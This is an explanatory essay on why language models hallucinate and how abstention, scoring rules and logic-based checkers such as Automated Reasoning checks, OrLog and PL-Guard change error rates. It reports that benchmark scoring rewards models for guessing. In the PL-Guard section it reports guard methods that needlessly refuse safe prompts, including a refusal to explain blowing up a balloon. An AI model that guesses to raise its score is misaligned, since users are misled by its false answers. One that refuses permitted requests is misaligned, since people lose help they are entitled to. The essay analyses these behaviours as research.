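Some facts follow no pattern, such as what a stranger had for lunch or someone's date of birth. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) shows how often a language model must get such facts wrong even if its training text contains no errors.

Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them concern people whose birthdays appear only once. In 1953 I. J. Good, building on an idea of Alan Turing's, published a method for estimating the chance that the next item will be new, which is roughly the share of items in the sample that appear exactly once. About 20% of the birthday statements that people go on to write will therefore concern someone whose birthday isn't in the training text. If a model imitates human writing closely, about 20% of its birthday statements will also concern such people.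 It has had no chance to learn these dates, so nearly all of those statements will be false, with about one in 365 right by chance.

The model could avoid these errors by only repeating its 1,000 training statements. But it would then give a total probability of 1 to statements that make up only about 80% of what people write, so it would predict new text badly. Kalai and Vempala call a gap of this kind miscalibration. Their bound is, in outline,

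hallucination rate ≥ (share of facts that appear once) − (miscalibration) − (small corrections)

The model that only repeats has a miscalibration of 0.2, so the bound drops to zero. If a model predicts text well, its miscalibration is close to zero and the bound is close to 20%. Training on text reduces miscalibration, because a badly miscalibrated model could improve its predictions just by rescaling its probabilities.

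In their 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues extend the result to models that receive questions and may answer "I don't know". With probability of at least 99%, the error rate satisfies

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, s is the share of them whose question appears exactly once with an answer, m is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, and δ is the miscalibration. For birthdays, m is 364. If s is 0.2, N is 100 million and δ is zero, the bound is about 0.2 − 0.005 − 0.015 = 0.18. With only a million examples, the third term is 0.12 and the bound falls to about 0.08. The paper also proves that a calibrated model can have an error rate as low as about s, so for large training sets the bound is close to the best possible.

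The proof compares a model's errors in generating statements with its errors in classifying them as valid or invalid. In the classification task, each statement is equally likely to be valid or a random error. Any language model can do this task by accepting the statements to which it gives a high enough probability. Kalai and colleagues show that a calibrated model's error rate in generation is at least about twice its error rate in classification. If a birthday never appeared in training, the model can classify statements about it no better than a coin toss, so the date it generates is almost always wrong.

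This argument covers only some hallucinations. Titles of published articles usually appear many times in training text, so Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for a model to invent them. They also find none for arithmetic errors, because arithmetic follows rules. They point out that the result supports letting a model consult a database of facts, even one that contains nothing beyond the training data. The bound also applies only to base models, which developers have not yet trained further. After further training, OpenAI's GPT-4 hallucinated less, and its probabilities became less well calibrated.

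The title of the 2024 paper can also mislead, because it uses "calibrated" in an unusual sense. In the theorem, a calibrated model produces each kind of statement about as often as people write it. A system that gives each possible birthday a probability of 1/365 is calibrated in the usual sense, and it never has to assert a false date.

### How scoring rewards guessing

Further training could teach a model to decline when it has no information. But Kalai and colleagues point out that most tests give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit. If a right answer scores 1 point, a model that guesses the birthdays of 365 strangers will average one point and 364 false answers. It will still rank above a model that declines every time, which scores zero but gives no false answers.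 Web search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, since guessing still raises the expected score whenever the search finds nothing.

Their proposed remedy is to print a confidence target t in the question itself. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If a model's answer has probability p of being right, its average score is

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

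This is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. A target of 0.5 makes the penalty 1 point, and a target of 0.9 makes it 9. With either target, guessing birthdays loses points.

Better scoring changes what a model gains from guessing, but the model still needs a good estimate of p. A probabilistic logic system can use the posterior it computes as its estimate, but the reliability of that posterior depends on the entries used to compute it.

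### A table of answers that never hallucinates

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is not inevitable, as many writers have claimed it is. Their counterexample is a database of answers joined to a calculator, which can answer questions such as the chemical symbol for gold or the sum of 3 and 8, and responds "I don't know" to everything else.

The program's entries must be true and remain true. An entry for the current prime minister can become false overnight, although one for gold's chemical symbol will stay correct. The program also has to match each question to the right entry, and a question about "Mercury" could concern a planet, a metal or a Roman god. A developer can meet both conditions for a fixed list of unambiguous questions whose answers don't change.

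Apart from the calculator, this system does no reasoning, and its safety comes from declining to answer. To separate the contributions of abstention and logic, suppose someone asks 1,000 questions about a family's history. A database holds the answers to 300, rules can derive another 250 from the stored facts, and a guess at any of the other 450 has a 10% chance of being right. All the facts and rules are true. These figures are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them.

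| System | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored answers, guesses otherwise | 370 | 630 | 0 |
| Stored answers, declines otherwise | 300 | 0 | 700 |
| Stored answers and rules, guesses otherwise | 595 | 405 | 0 |
| Stored answers and rules, declines otherwise | 550 | 0 | 450 |

Declining to answer eliminates the errors with or without the rules, but the rules make the system more useful by leaving fewer questions to decline. The claim that the system makes no errors therefore depends mostly on abstention. Logic matters a great deal if the claim is also that the system answers a wide range of questions, because a few rules let it answer questions that nobody thought to put in a table.

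Probabilistic inference also helps a program decide when to decline to answer. In the dating universe, the probability that Jack and Jill date is 0.288. An operator who wants 90% confidence can have the program decline, since neither "yes" nor "no" reaches 0.9. A plain table has no probability to compare with that threshold.

### If a logic system had to answer everything

The theorem about facts that appear once applies to any algorithm that learns from examples and then produces statements, not just neural networks. It would therefore apply to a probabilistic logic system that learned birthdays from the same text. About 20% of the questions concern people whose birthdays the system was never given. If it must name one date for each person, it gets 364 out of 365 of those questions wrong, so its overall error rate is at least 19.9%, however good its inference is.

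Logic can help where facts have a pattern. If the knowledge base records that Ann and Bob are twins, a rule can usually derive Bob's birthday from Ann's. The theorem doesn't apply to such a birthday because it isn't arbitrary. A language model can often make the same inference if it has both facts. Neither system can derive a birthday from unrelated facts.

Xu and co-authors (2024) give a different argument that hallucination is inevitable, based on the theory of computation. They count any output other than the correct one as a hallucination. Suppose we number all the systems that a company could build, and all the questions. We then define the correct answer to each question as something other than what the system with the same number outputs for it. Every system is therefore wrong about at least one question. This construction works for any kind of program, so it applies to logic engines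 as much as to language models.

This argument is weak evidence about real systems, since the correct answers are chosen only to make the systems on the list fail. It doesn't imply that a model must be wrong about the capital of France. But natural questions can also make errors unavoidable. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. A system that has to answer "yes" or "no" to every such question within a finite time will therefore get some wrong.

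A system that may decline to answer can avoid all these errors. It can run the program in question for an hour, answer "yes" if it stops, and otherwise answer "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues discuss the related case of a request to decrypt a coded message. A knowledge base might contain a complete definition of the cipher that implies the message, but deriving it would take longer than the age of the universe. Without the key, the only safe answer for any system is to decline. Both arguments that errors are inevitable therefore apply only to logic systems that must always answer.

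### What an explicit system does with a missing fact

An explicit system doesn't automatically decline to answer when a fact is missing. Many databases and logic programs treat anything they cannot derive as false, which is called the closed-world assumption. This makes sense for an airline's timetable, where a flight that isn't listed isn't running, but it is dangerous in a hospital, where a missing record of a penicillin allergy may only mean that nobody asked the patient.

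ProbLog also makes this assumption and gives a probability of 0 to any statement that has no possible proof. If the program contains nothing about Jill's birthday, a user who asks whether she was born on 1 March gets 0, and so does a user who asks about any other date. One of these denials is false, and a user may well take all of them for knowledge.

Under the open-world assumption, a missing fact is unknown, so the system can answer "no" only if it can derive that the statement is false. For example, it can deny that Jill was born in May if it has an entry that she was born in June and a rule that people have one birthday. This is safer, but it leaves many ordinary questions unanswered. The absence of a Tuesday flight from a timetable, for instance, would not establish that there isn't one.

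A modeller can mix the two by declaring which lists are complete. The hospital's list of wards may be complete while its list of allergies isn't. Google's researchers in effect did this when they tested against Freebase, treating its values for a subject and predicate as complete whenever it had any. But such a declaration may be wrong. For example, a person can have two nationalities while the knowledge base lists only one.

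### Intervals instead of a single number

A system can also report exactly how much its stored probabilities determine. Nils Nilsson developed this approach in the 1980s. Let p be the statement that it will rain tonight and q the statement that tonight's match is cancelled. Suppose p has probability 0.7 and the if-then statement "p implies q" has probability 0.9.

An if-then statement of this kind is false only when p is true and q is false. So the probability that it rains and the match goes ahead is 0.1. Rain has a total probability of 0.7, which leaves 0.6 for rain with the match off. The remaining 0.3 is the probability of a dry night, and the knowledge base contains nothing about whether the match is off then. It might be off on every dry night or on none. Therefore

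0.6 ≤ P(q) ≤ 0.9

Any single number inside this range needs a further assumption. Treating the match as equally likely to be on or off when it's dry gives 0.75. A modeller who reads the 0.9 as a rule strength and assumes that only rain can stop the match gets 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 from Coppola's OR formula. The interval shows the uncertainty that the missing information leaves. It is enough to establish that a cancellation is more likely than not, but not whether its probability reaches 80%.

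Intervals widen as a chain of reasoning gets longer. Each additional if-then statement with probability 0.9 can lower the bottom of the interval by 0.1. After seven such links, the original 0.7 only places the probability of the final statement between 0 and 0.9. Narrowing the interval requires more facts or an assumption such as independence, and if the assumption is false, the narrower interval may be wrong.

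### Coppola's default of 0.5

Coppola takes another route. If his system can't construct a derivation, it returns a probability of 0.5, which he labels "unknown".

0.5 is a poor label for "no derivation" because it is also the strength of a "sometimes" rule in his system. If people who meet sometimes like each other, and Jack has definitely met Jill, then the system can prove that he likes her with probability 0.5. If the knowledge base contains nothing about Jack and Ann, the probability that he likes Ann is also 0.5. Equal evidence for and against would give 0.5 as well. A user can tell these cases apart by inspecting the proof tree, but a program that receives only the number can't. A separate marker for "no derivation" would be a simple fix.

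Assigning a probability of 0.5 to claims the knowledge base has no information about can be incoherent. Suppose exactly one of three runners won a race and the knowledge base has no information about them. The system gives each runner a probability of 0.5, for a total of 1.5. If a ticket pays 1 when its runner wins, a bettor can sell the system a third of a ticket on each runner for 0.5 in total, pay out a third, and keep a sixth whoever won. The three probabilities do fit a single distribution in which all three runners might have won, so the error is the missing rule that exactly one did. If the modeller adds that rule, exact inference gives each runner a third and the guaranteed profit disappears.

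The problem grows with the number of competing answers. The table compares treatments of Jill's birthday when nothing is on record about it. Ignoring leap years, exactly one of the 365 dates is right, so their probabilities should add up to 1.

| Treatment of the missing fact | Jill was born on 1 March | Total over 365 dates |
|---|---|---|
| Closed world | 0 | 0 |
| Coppola's default | 0.5 | 182.5 |
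| A rule that exactly one date is right, with all dates equally likely | 1/365 | 1 |
| Interval, without such a rule | between 0 and 1 | not determined |
| Open world | unknown | none |

The default can also leak into other conclusions. Suppose the knowledge base lists ten mishaps, each of which usually makes a train late, and contains no information on whether any of them has happened. If each mishap enters Coppola's OR formula with a probability of 0.5, the probability that the train is late is

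1 − (1 − 0.9 × 0.5)¹⁰ ≈ 0.997

The system then gives a probability close to 1 that the train is late, even with no reports of trouble. A modeller can prevent this by entering realistic rates for each mishap. Otherwise the system returns an answer it didn't derive from its knowledge base, and a reader may not recognise it as a guess.

### Error and coverage in late 2026

Language models now decline to answer far more often than they did a year ago, although the leading models differ widely. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures this with a set of difficult factual questions. The original set had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health, business and software (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*). The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so declining carries no penalty. This corresponds to a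 confidence target of 0.5. When the company launched the test in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to give a false answer than a correct one (Artificial Analysis, 2025).

Gemini 3 Pro Preview led an early ranking with a score of 13, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. It answered 54% of the questions correctly. Its hallucination rate in this test was 88%, meaning that it gave wrong answers to 88% of the questions it didn't get right.

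On the revised question set, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Gemini 4 Carbon first, with a score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, but scores 46. One can estimate from these figures how each model's answers divide, though the rows may not add up to exactly 100 because of rounding.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly answered | Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers |
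|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview (late 2025) | 54% | 41% | 5% | 43% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (2026) | 68% | 22% | 10% | 24% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (2026) | 59% | 5% | 37% | 7% |

From the older Gemini model to the newer one, the share of right answers rose by about 5 percentage points and the share of wrong answers fell by about 36. Most of the improvement therefore came from the newer model declining questions that the older one would have got wrong. The two models faced somewhat different questions, but revising the questions lowered scores by only 2 points on average, which can't explain a change of this size.

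Claude Fable 5.1 gives more right answers than Gemini 4 Carbon, but also more than four times as many wrong ones. Gemini 4 Carbon is the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. A wrong answer would certainly do that much harm in a pharmacy, though it might not in a pub quiz.

The hallucination rate is a poor guide on its own. Suppose a model gets 90 questions right and 5 wrong, and declines 5. Its hallucination rate is 50%. If it then learns the answers to four of the questions it declined, its rate rises to 83%, even though it still gets only 5 wrong. A model with a low rate can also have low coverage. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate in the test, 4%, but its score isn't among the top three, so it answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

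By the same arithmetic, a knowledge base that could answer 30% of these questions, and got 95% of those answers right, would score 27, about half of Gemini 4 Carbon's score. At the same accuracy, it would have to answer 60% to match Gemini 4 Carbon. It would get 5% of the questions it answered wrong, compared with about 7% for Gemini 4 Carbon. A knowledge base should do much better than this in a narrow field, where a company can achieve high coverage with entries that people have checked. But over a broad range of difficult questions, a careful language model now combines wide coverage with an error rate close to that of a knowledge base with one false entry in twenty. The questions are difficult by design, so none of these rates describes everyday use.

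Scoring has begun to change in the way Kalai and colleagues wanted. Artificial Analysis (2026) gives 10% of the weight in its general ranking to accuracy on this test and 5% to avoiding hallucination. In a second ranking, for models built to make decisions, a right answer always scores above 50 out of 100 and a wrong one below 50, and the model's confidence determines how far (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Two of the tests in this ranking offer an option to decline. They also use ten different phrasings, which makes it harder for a model to do well just by recognising a familiar one.

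### Training models to abstain

A model can decline to answer at the right times only if it has an internal signal that distinguishes questions it can answer from those it can't. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for such a signal in ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They mixed answerable questions with ones that had no definite answer or lacked the information needed to answer them.

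For each question, the researchers compared two scores just before the model produced its first token: the highest score of any token that could begin a phrase such as "I don't know", and the highest score of any other token. The model leaned towards answering if the second score was higher. This comparison correctly predicted in 97.6% of cases whether the model would answer. On average, the models leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions. But for a random pair of questions, one answerable and one not, the gap between the scores favoured answering more strongly for the answerable one 81% of the time on average.

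Nguyen and colleagues found that a small part of each network, typically about 5% of its components, determines whether the model answers or declines. The components that promote answering act in the earlier layers, while those that promote declining act later and are often too weak to reverse the decision. Even when the researchers multiplied the output of the later components by 1,000, the models gave about as many unsupported answers as before.

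A small classifier that used the activity of these components worked better. It chose correctly between answering and declining 12.2 percentage points more often than the models did on their own, and it reduced needless refusals by a factor of 2.5. It also helped on benchmarks outside its training, and the method gave similar gains on models with 27 to 35 billion parameters. This suggests that some unsupported answers occur because the network fails to use information it already has, and that developers can correct this without adding facts. The method helps less when a model confuses one person's birthday with another's, because the question has an answer and nothing about it looks unusual.

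Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, tested two ways of improving abstention in Qwen3-14B, a small open model. Their scoring rule has the same effect as Kalai and colleagues' confidence target: answering scores better on average than abstaining only when the chance of being right exceeds a stated threshold. In the first approach, they trained the model itself with rewards based on this rule. The results were inconclusive, though the researchers had limited computing power and used only 504 training questions.

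In the second approach, they left the model unchanged and trained a separate selector to estimate how likely each proposed answer was to be right. The system showed an answer only if the estimate exceeded the threshold. They compared the selector with a simpler filter, which asked the original model whether its answer was true and adjusted the resulting probability.

On a set of trivia questions, the selector raised coverage from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut the error rate among the answers from 23.0% to 14.5%. The error rate fell because the system gave more right answers, about 264 per 1,000 questions instead of about 155, while errors stayed at about 45. Automatic grading may have marked some valid answers as wrong because they didn't match the expected wording, but the result held up in a partial check by people.

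On NQ-Open, a second set of factual questions, the selector again beat the filter but scored below zero, so it did worse than a program that answered "I don't know" to every question. The researchers had set the selector's probabilities using the first set of questions, and those probabilities didn't transfer well enough to the second.

Probabilistic logic systems can have the same problem. A program can easily check whether a knowledge base contains an entry, but whether it should show that entry depends on the entry's probability, which someone has to set from data. If a system had rejected every entry with a probability below 0.1 among the facts Google collected from the web, it would have been wrong about one in five of the entries it rejected.

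## Translating between ordinary language and logic

Before a probabilistic logic system can answer a question in ordinary language, a person or a program has to translate the question into a formal statement such as dates(jack, jill), a step called formalisation. LP-LM did this with grammar rules for very simple sentences, and most newer systems use a language model. If the translation is wrong, the system answers a question the user didn't ask, even if its proof is sound.

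### One rule with two meanings

Suppose a museum has the rule "Pensioners and students with a museum card enter free, and everyone else pays." Ann is a pensioner without a card, and she asks the museum's website whether she can enter free. The phrase "with a museum card" may apply only to students, or to pensioners as well.

| Who needs a card | Condition for free entry | Does Ann enter free? |
|---|---|---|
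| Only students | pensioner(x) or (student(x) and card(x)) | Yes |
| Pensioners and students | (pensioner(x) or student(x)) and card(x) | No |

Each answer follows logically from its formula and the stored facts about Ann. If the website uses the stricter formula, it returns "no" with a short proof: free entry requires a card, and Ann doesn't have one. The proof doesn't show that the museum may have meant something else, so to find the mistake, Ann would have to go back to the original rule and notice its other meaning.

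A probabilistic logic system can store both formulas. If there is a 70% chance that only students need a card, the system can report that Ann enters free with probability 0.7. This answer reflects the uncertainty better than a plain "no", but someone first has to notice that the rule is ambiguous. Ann would do better to phone the museum and ask which meaning its staff intended.

Errors can also occur when a program translates the result back into ordinary language. Suppose the knowledge base doesn't record whether Bob, a student, has a card, so the system can't derive that he enters free or that he pays. If a language model translates this result as "Bob can't enter free", the translation is wrong because the system hasn't ruled out free entry.

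### Coppola's parser

In his February 2026 paper, Coppola translates sentences with a hand-built grammar. A lexicon gives each word a meaning and a type. For example, "mortal" is a property of one thing, while "trusts" relates one person to another. The program looks up the important words, skips small ones such as "the", "of" and "she", and uses the types it finds to choose one of 16 grammar rules. It translates "All men are mortal" into

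always [x:e]: man(theme: x) -> mortal(theme: x)

Here e is the type of ordinary objects, and "theme" marks the thing that has the property. The same sentence and lexicon always produce the same formula.

The grammar gave the correct formula for all 33 test sentences, which include "Superman flies" and "If two people trust each other, they are allies". But the lexicon already specified each word's meaning, so the test leaves out much of what makes translation hard. Coppola also fixed the grammar's failures as he found them, as he did in his inference tests. Even if the sentences had been a random sample, a perfect score on 33 would be compatible with an error rate of up to about 9%.

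Skipping small words is also risky. One of the grammar's patterns covers "If a girl loves a successful man, she is ambitious". Replacing "she" with "he" makes the man the ambitious one, but a program that ignored the pronoun would produce the same formula for both sentences.

Coppola plans to have a language model resolve ambiguities before the grammar runs. In spring 2025, he tested GPT-4 on 20 sentences, each containing a phrase that could attach to more than one part of the sentence, as "with a museum card" can. GPT-4 chose correctly in 19 (95%), while the Stanford Parser, a conventional program, got 10 right. With so few sentences, GPT-4's true accuracy could plausibly be from 76% to 99%. Even at 95%, it would have a 36% chance of getting every such phrase right in a policy with 20 of them, assuming independent errors.

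When Coppola asked GPT-4 to judge parses of the same 20 sentences, it did no better than guessing until he identified the ambiguous phrase, after which it again scored 95%. General knowledge helps with a sentence like "She ate the pizza with a fork", because a fork isn't a pizza topping, but it can't determine what the museum meant.

The 12.4% comes from a different task, in which Coppola asked GPT-4o for the full grammatical structure of each sentence, including which other word each word depends on. GPT-4o got 12.4% of these links right, compared with 91.3% for the Stanford Parser. He concludes that language models can't replace grammars when the output has to follow an exact structure.

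That conclusion is too broad. He tested one model, now old, and gave it no worked examples. The task was to label grammar, not to translate sentences into logic, and a model can understand a sentence without knowing a particular labelling scheme. By late 2026, language models were writing research-level proofs in formal languages whose rules are at least as strict.

Coppola's tests show that a grammar can translate short, prepared sentences and that a language model can resolve many ambiguities once they are identified. The tests don't measure how often the whole system would answer an ordinary question correctly, because Coppola left connecting the parser to the inference engine for later work. The grammar handles the sentences in only 12 of his 44 inference tests.

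### LINC and Logic-LM

In two systems from 2023, LINC and Logic-LM, the language model writes the formulas and a separate program does the reasoning. LINC translates a problem into first-order logic, which can express "all" and "some", and passes it to the theorem prover Prover9. Logic-LM can use several formal languages and has the language model revise its formulas.

A formula can be grammatically correct and still have the wrong meaning, so checking the syntax isn't enough. LINC therefore generates several translations of each problem, runs the prover on each and takes a majority vote. Voting removes occasional mistakes, but it can make a systematic misreading worse. If the model wrongly requires pensioners to have a card in 80% of its translations, a vote among many translations will almost always give Ann the wrong answer.

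The vote can also count different formulas as agreeing, for example when two mistranslations both lead to "unknown". An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, point out that LINC compares only the results, whereas their system compares the translations. Hoveyda, Piepenbrock and colleagues (2026), in *OrLog*, add that LINC needs exact translations and complete information. Logic puzzles usually supply all the relevant facts, but everyday questions seldom do.

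### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Amazon sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks, which tests a chatbot's answers against a company's written policy. According to a paper by An and colleagues, who mostly work at Amazon, a language model translates the policy into logical rules. The company's staff can then inspect the rules, test them on examples and correct them before customers use the chatbot. The service keeps one set of rules that people can improve over time, whereas LINC and Logic-LM translate the background information again for every problem.

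When the chatbot answers a question, several language models separately translate the exchange into a claim of the form "if P, then C". P contains the facts the customer has given, and C is the chatbot's conclusion. A satisfiability solver then checks whether the translations agree in meaning. By default, the service uses three models and requires all three to agree. It approves the answer as valid if

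(policy rules and P) ⊨ C

where ⊨ means "entails". If the rules and facts entail that C is false, the answer is invalid. If they entail neither C nor its opposite, the service gives one scenario in which C is true and another in which it is false. It has separate results for ambiguous translations and for text it can't translate, so an operator can tell a gap in the policy from a failure of formalisation. Coppola's default of 0.5 doesn't make this distinction.

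#### A park with complicated prices

An and colleagues illustrate the service with a park's price list. Admission costs $50, or 75% of that in the low season. Visitors over 65 get a 40% discount but pay a $10 processing fee. Visitors can pay up to half the admission price in credits, which are worth $1 each and cost $3 for five. Anyone who uses credits gets a discount of at most 25%. A 10% tax applies to "the final expense". A visitor over 65 has $35.40 to spend in the low season, and a chatbot answers that this is not enough.

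The chatbot seems to be right if the visitor buys no credits, since the visit then costs (50 × 0.75 × 0.6 + 10) × 1.1 = $35.75. But buying 15 credits for $9 brings the visit within the budget. The price before tax is then 50 × 0.75 × 0.75 + 10 = $38.125, of which credits cover $15 and cash covers $23.125. Including the $9 for credits, the visitor spends $32.125, or $35.34 with tax. The service finds this possibility and does not approve the chatbot's answer. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, both released in 2025, wrongly classified the answer as valid.

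The price list is ambiguous, however. The paper's calculation applies the tax to the $32.125 that the visitor spends. If "the final expense" means the admission price, the tax is 10% of $38.125 and the total is $35.94. The chatbot would then be right, provided that visitors have to use all the credits they buy, as they do in that calculation. Checking whether three translations of the question agree wouldn't reveal this ambiguity, because it is in the price list. Someone at the park has to decide what the tax applies to.

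#### What the accuracy figure covers

The paper's headline result is a "soundness" of more than 99%. An and colleagues define soundness as 100% minus the percentage of all decisions that are wrong approvals, which differs from the term's meaning in logic. A program that approved nothing would score 100% by this measure.

On a benchmark called ConditionalQA-logic, the service approved 179 of 1,689 answers, and 10 of those approvals were wrong. The reported soundness of 99.4% comes from dividing those 10 errors by all 1,689 answers, which gives an error rate of about 0.6%. But a customer who receives an approved answer needs to know how often approved answers are wrong, which is 10 out of 179, or 5.6%.

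The service reached this level by withholding approval from 89% of the answers. It approved only 169 of the 1,131 valid ones. The table compares the service with a single-translation version and with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 language model that judged the answers directly after extended reasoning.

| Method | Right approvals | Wrong approvals | Share of approvals that were wrong | Share of valid answers approved | Soundness as An and colleagues define it |
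|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Reasoning checks, three translations | 169 | 10 | 5.6% | 14.9% | 99.4% |
| Automated Reasoning checks, one translation | 317 | 27 | 7.8% | 28.0% | 98.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | 622 | 49 | 7.3% | 55.0% | 97.1% |

The full service let through about a fifth as many wrong answers as the language model did, mostly because it approved fewer answers overall. This could matter a great deal to a bank or an insurer. Among approved answers, the error rate was 5.6% for the service and 7.3% for the language model. One group had only 10 errors, so the gap could easily be due to chance. A company using the service also has to decide what to do with the nine in ten answers that the service doesn't approve. It could have the chatbot revise them using the solver's feedback, or pass them to a member of staff.

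The solver's reasoning is valid, so most of the 10 wrong approvals probably come from mistranslated policies or answers, although some of the benchmark's labels may also be wrong. Vetting the rules carefully should reduce these errors.

### OrLog and PL-Guard

Amazon's service works with rules that hold with certainty. OrLog and PL-Guard use ProbLog instead, and a language model supplies the probabilities. Both give the model a simple statement, ask whether it is true or false, and compare the scores of the two possible answers:

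P(statement) = exp(z_True) / (exp(z_True) + exp(z_False))

Here z_True and z_False are the model's scores for "True" and "False" as the next token. ProbLog treats the result as the probability of a fact, so any error in the scores carries over to the answer. Li, He and Li found that probabilities read from a model's first token can be especially incoherent.

#### Searching with "and", "or" and "not"

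OrLog handles searches with several conditions, such as "museums in Paris or Amsterdam but not art museums". An ordinary search engine first finds 20 candidates. A language model turns the query into the formula

museum(x) and (paris(x) or amsterdam(x)) and not art(x)

and a language model then scores each condition for each candidate. ProbLog combines the scores, and OrLog ranks the candidates by the result. Suppose a candidate has invented scores of 0.95 for being a museum, 0.9 for Paris, 0.05 for Amsterdam and 0.2 for being an art museum. Its probability is 0.95 × (1 − 0.1 × 0.95) × 0.8, or about 0.69.

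This treats the conditions as independent, which they often aren't. If the scores for Paris and Amsterdam were both 0.5, ProbLog would calculate a probability of 0.75 that the museum is in one of the two cities. The scores imply a probability of 1, because a museum can't be in both cities. As with the three runners, the formula that the language model extracts from the query is missing the rule that the possibilities exclude each other.

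Hoveyda and colleagues tested OrLog on 1,727 queries. For comparison, they asked the same language model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, to decide directly whether each candidate matched. The table shows how often the top result was correct with the better of the two search engines they tried.

| Method | Model sees only the candidate's name | Model also sees a Wikipedia description |
|---|---|---|
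| Search engine alone | 18.2% | 18.2% |
| Language model decides | 19.2% | 26.3% |
| OrLog | 16.1% | 30.8% |

With descriptions, OrLog did best. It helped most with "or" queries, where the language model sometimes rejected a suitable candidate because it met only one condition. OrLog also needed about 90% fewer generated tokens. Without descriptions, the model's scores were so unreliable that exact inference on them did worse than using no logic at all.

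The comparison favours OrLog somewhat, because the language model generated only about 50 tokens before its decision. Current models can reason at much greater length and are less likely to confuse "or" with "and". Most of OrLog's top results were still wrong. The search engine found at least one correct candidate for only 57% of the queries, so no ranking could have helped with the rest. Hoveyda and colleagues couldn't measure how many formulas were correct because they had no reference translations, although the formulas they inspected seemed satisfactory.

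#### Checking a chatbot's replies

In *PL-Guard*, Chatterji, Wang and colleagues (2026) use the same approach to stop a chatbot from helping with harmful requests. They wrote a policy as ProbLog rules with help from GPT-5.5 and checked the rules by hand. Under one rule, a reply is unsafe if the user asks about weapons and the reply gives instructions. The chatbot, a version of Microsoft's Phi-3 with 14 billion parameters, drafts a reply and scores 16 conditions about the exchange. If ProbLog gives any safety rule a probability above 0.5, the chatbot has to refuse or rewrite the reply. If ProbLog finds that the chatbot has refused a harmless request, the chatbot has to answer.

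The benchmark, XSTest, has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones, many of which sound dangerous. Chatterji and colleagues compared PL-Guard with an unguarded chatbot, with putting the policy in the prompt, and with asking the same language model to judge the reply. A different language model graded the results.

| Method | Harmful replies to 200 unsafe prompts | Needless refusals of 250 safe prompts |
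|---|---|---|
| No guard | 44 (22.0%) | 5 (2.0%) |
| Policy in the prompt | 0 (0.0%) | 83 (33.2%) |
| Language model as judge | 12 (6.0%) | 13 (5.2%) |
| PL-Guard | 1 (0.5%) | 36 (14.4%) |

PL-Guard prevented 11 more harmful replies than the judge but refused 23 more safe requests. On this mix of prompts, PL-Guard is the better choice if a harmful reply is more than about twice as bad as a needless refusal. Harmful requests are much rarer in everyday use, so needless refusals would matter more there, although ordinary prompts are also less likely to cause them.

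PL-Guard records the scores behind each decision, which helps developers find the cause of an error. When a user asked how to blow up a balloon, the chatbot at first refused. The scores were 0.867 for the chatbot having refused and 0.621 for the request being harmless. ProbLog multiplied them to get 0.54, just above the threshold, so PL-Guard told the chatbot to answer. The threshold causes the same problem here as in the dating universe. Two conditions with scores of 0.7 each give only 0.49, which is below the threshold, so the rule has no effect.

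In another case, a user asked how to get someone else's official record. The language model gave a probability of 0.060 that the request was harmful and 0.107 that the reply gave harmful instructions, so ProbLog put the probability of unsafe help at 0.006. Chatterji and colleagues conclude that ProbLog calculated correctly from bad inputs. They suggest adding conditions about other people's records and whether the user has permission to see them. They also admit that the benchmark's label is debatable, since the chatbot only directed the user to the appropriate government office.

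### Proofs that a computer checks

Mathematics is the strongest case for combining language models with logic. Lean is a language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs that a computer can check step by step. In December 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology, and Lean confirmed the proof.

GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains the conjecture that every smooth space with the topology of the four-dimensional sphere is smoothly equivalent to that sphere. Two spaces have the same topology if their points can be matched one to one, continuously in both directions. They are smoothly equivalent if some such matching is also smooth in both directions. A single exception, called an exotic sphere, is enough to disprove the conjecture.

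Language models can make mistakes in proofs, but Lean rejects any proof with an invalid step, so the model's failed attempts don't matter. The argument that a system can't hallucinate is about as strong here as it can be, because the derivation is valid and its premises are definitions and a few standard axioms that most mathematicians accept, rather than a birthday someone entered incorrectly or a probability a language model guessed.

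People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended. For example, the function y = x³ matches the points of one line with those of another. It is smooth, but its inverse isn't, because the cube root has no finite slope at zero. The two lines are still smoothly equivalent, because matching each point with itself is smooth in both directions. A proof that a sphere is exotic must therefore rule out every matching that is smooth in both directions. If someone had written "some matching is not smooth" instead of "no matching is smooth", even the ordinary sphere would have met the condition. Lean would have accepted a proof of that statement, but it would not have proved the conjecture.

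*GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) compares the formal statement with the standard one. OpenAI adapted its statement from Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean. It requires the exotic sphere to be a smooth four-dimensional space that has the topology of the ordinary sphere but is not smoothly equivalent to it, which is the standard definition.

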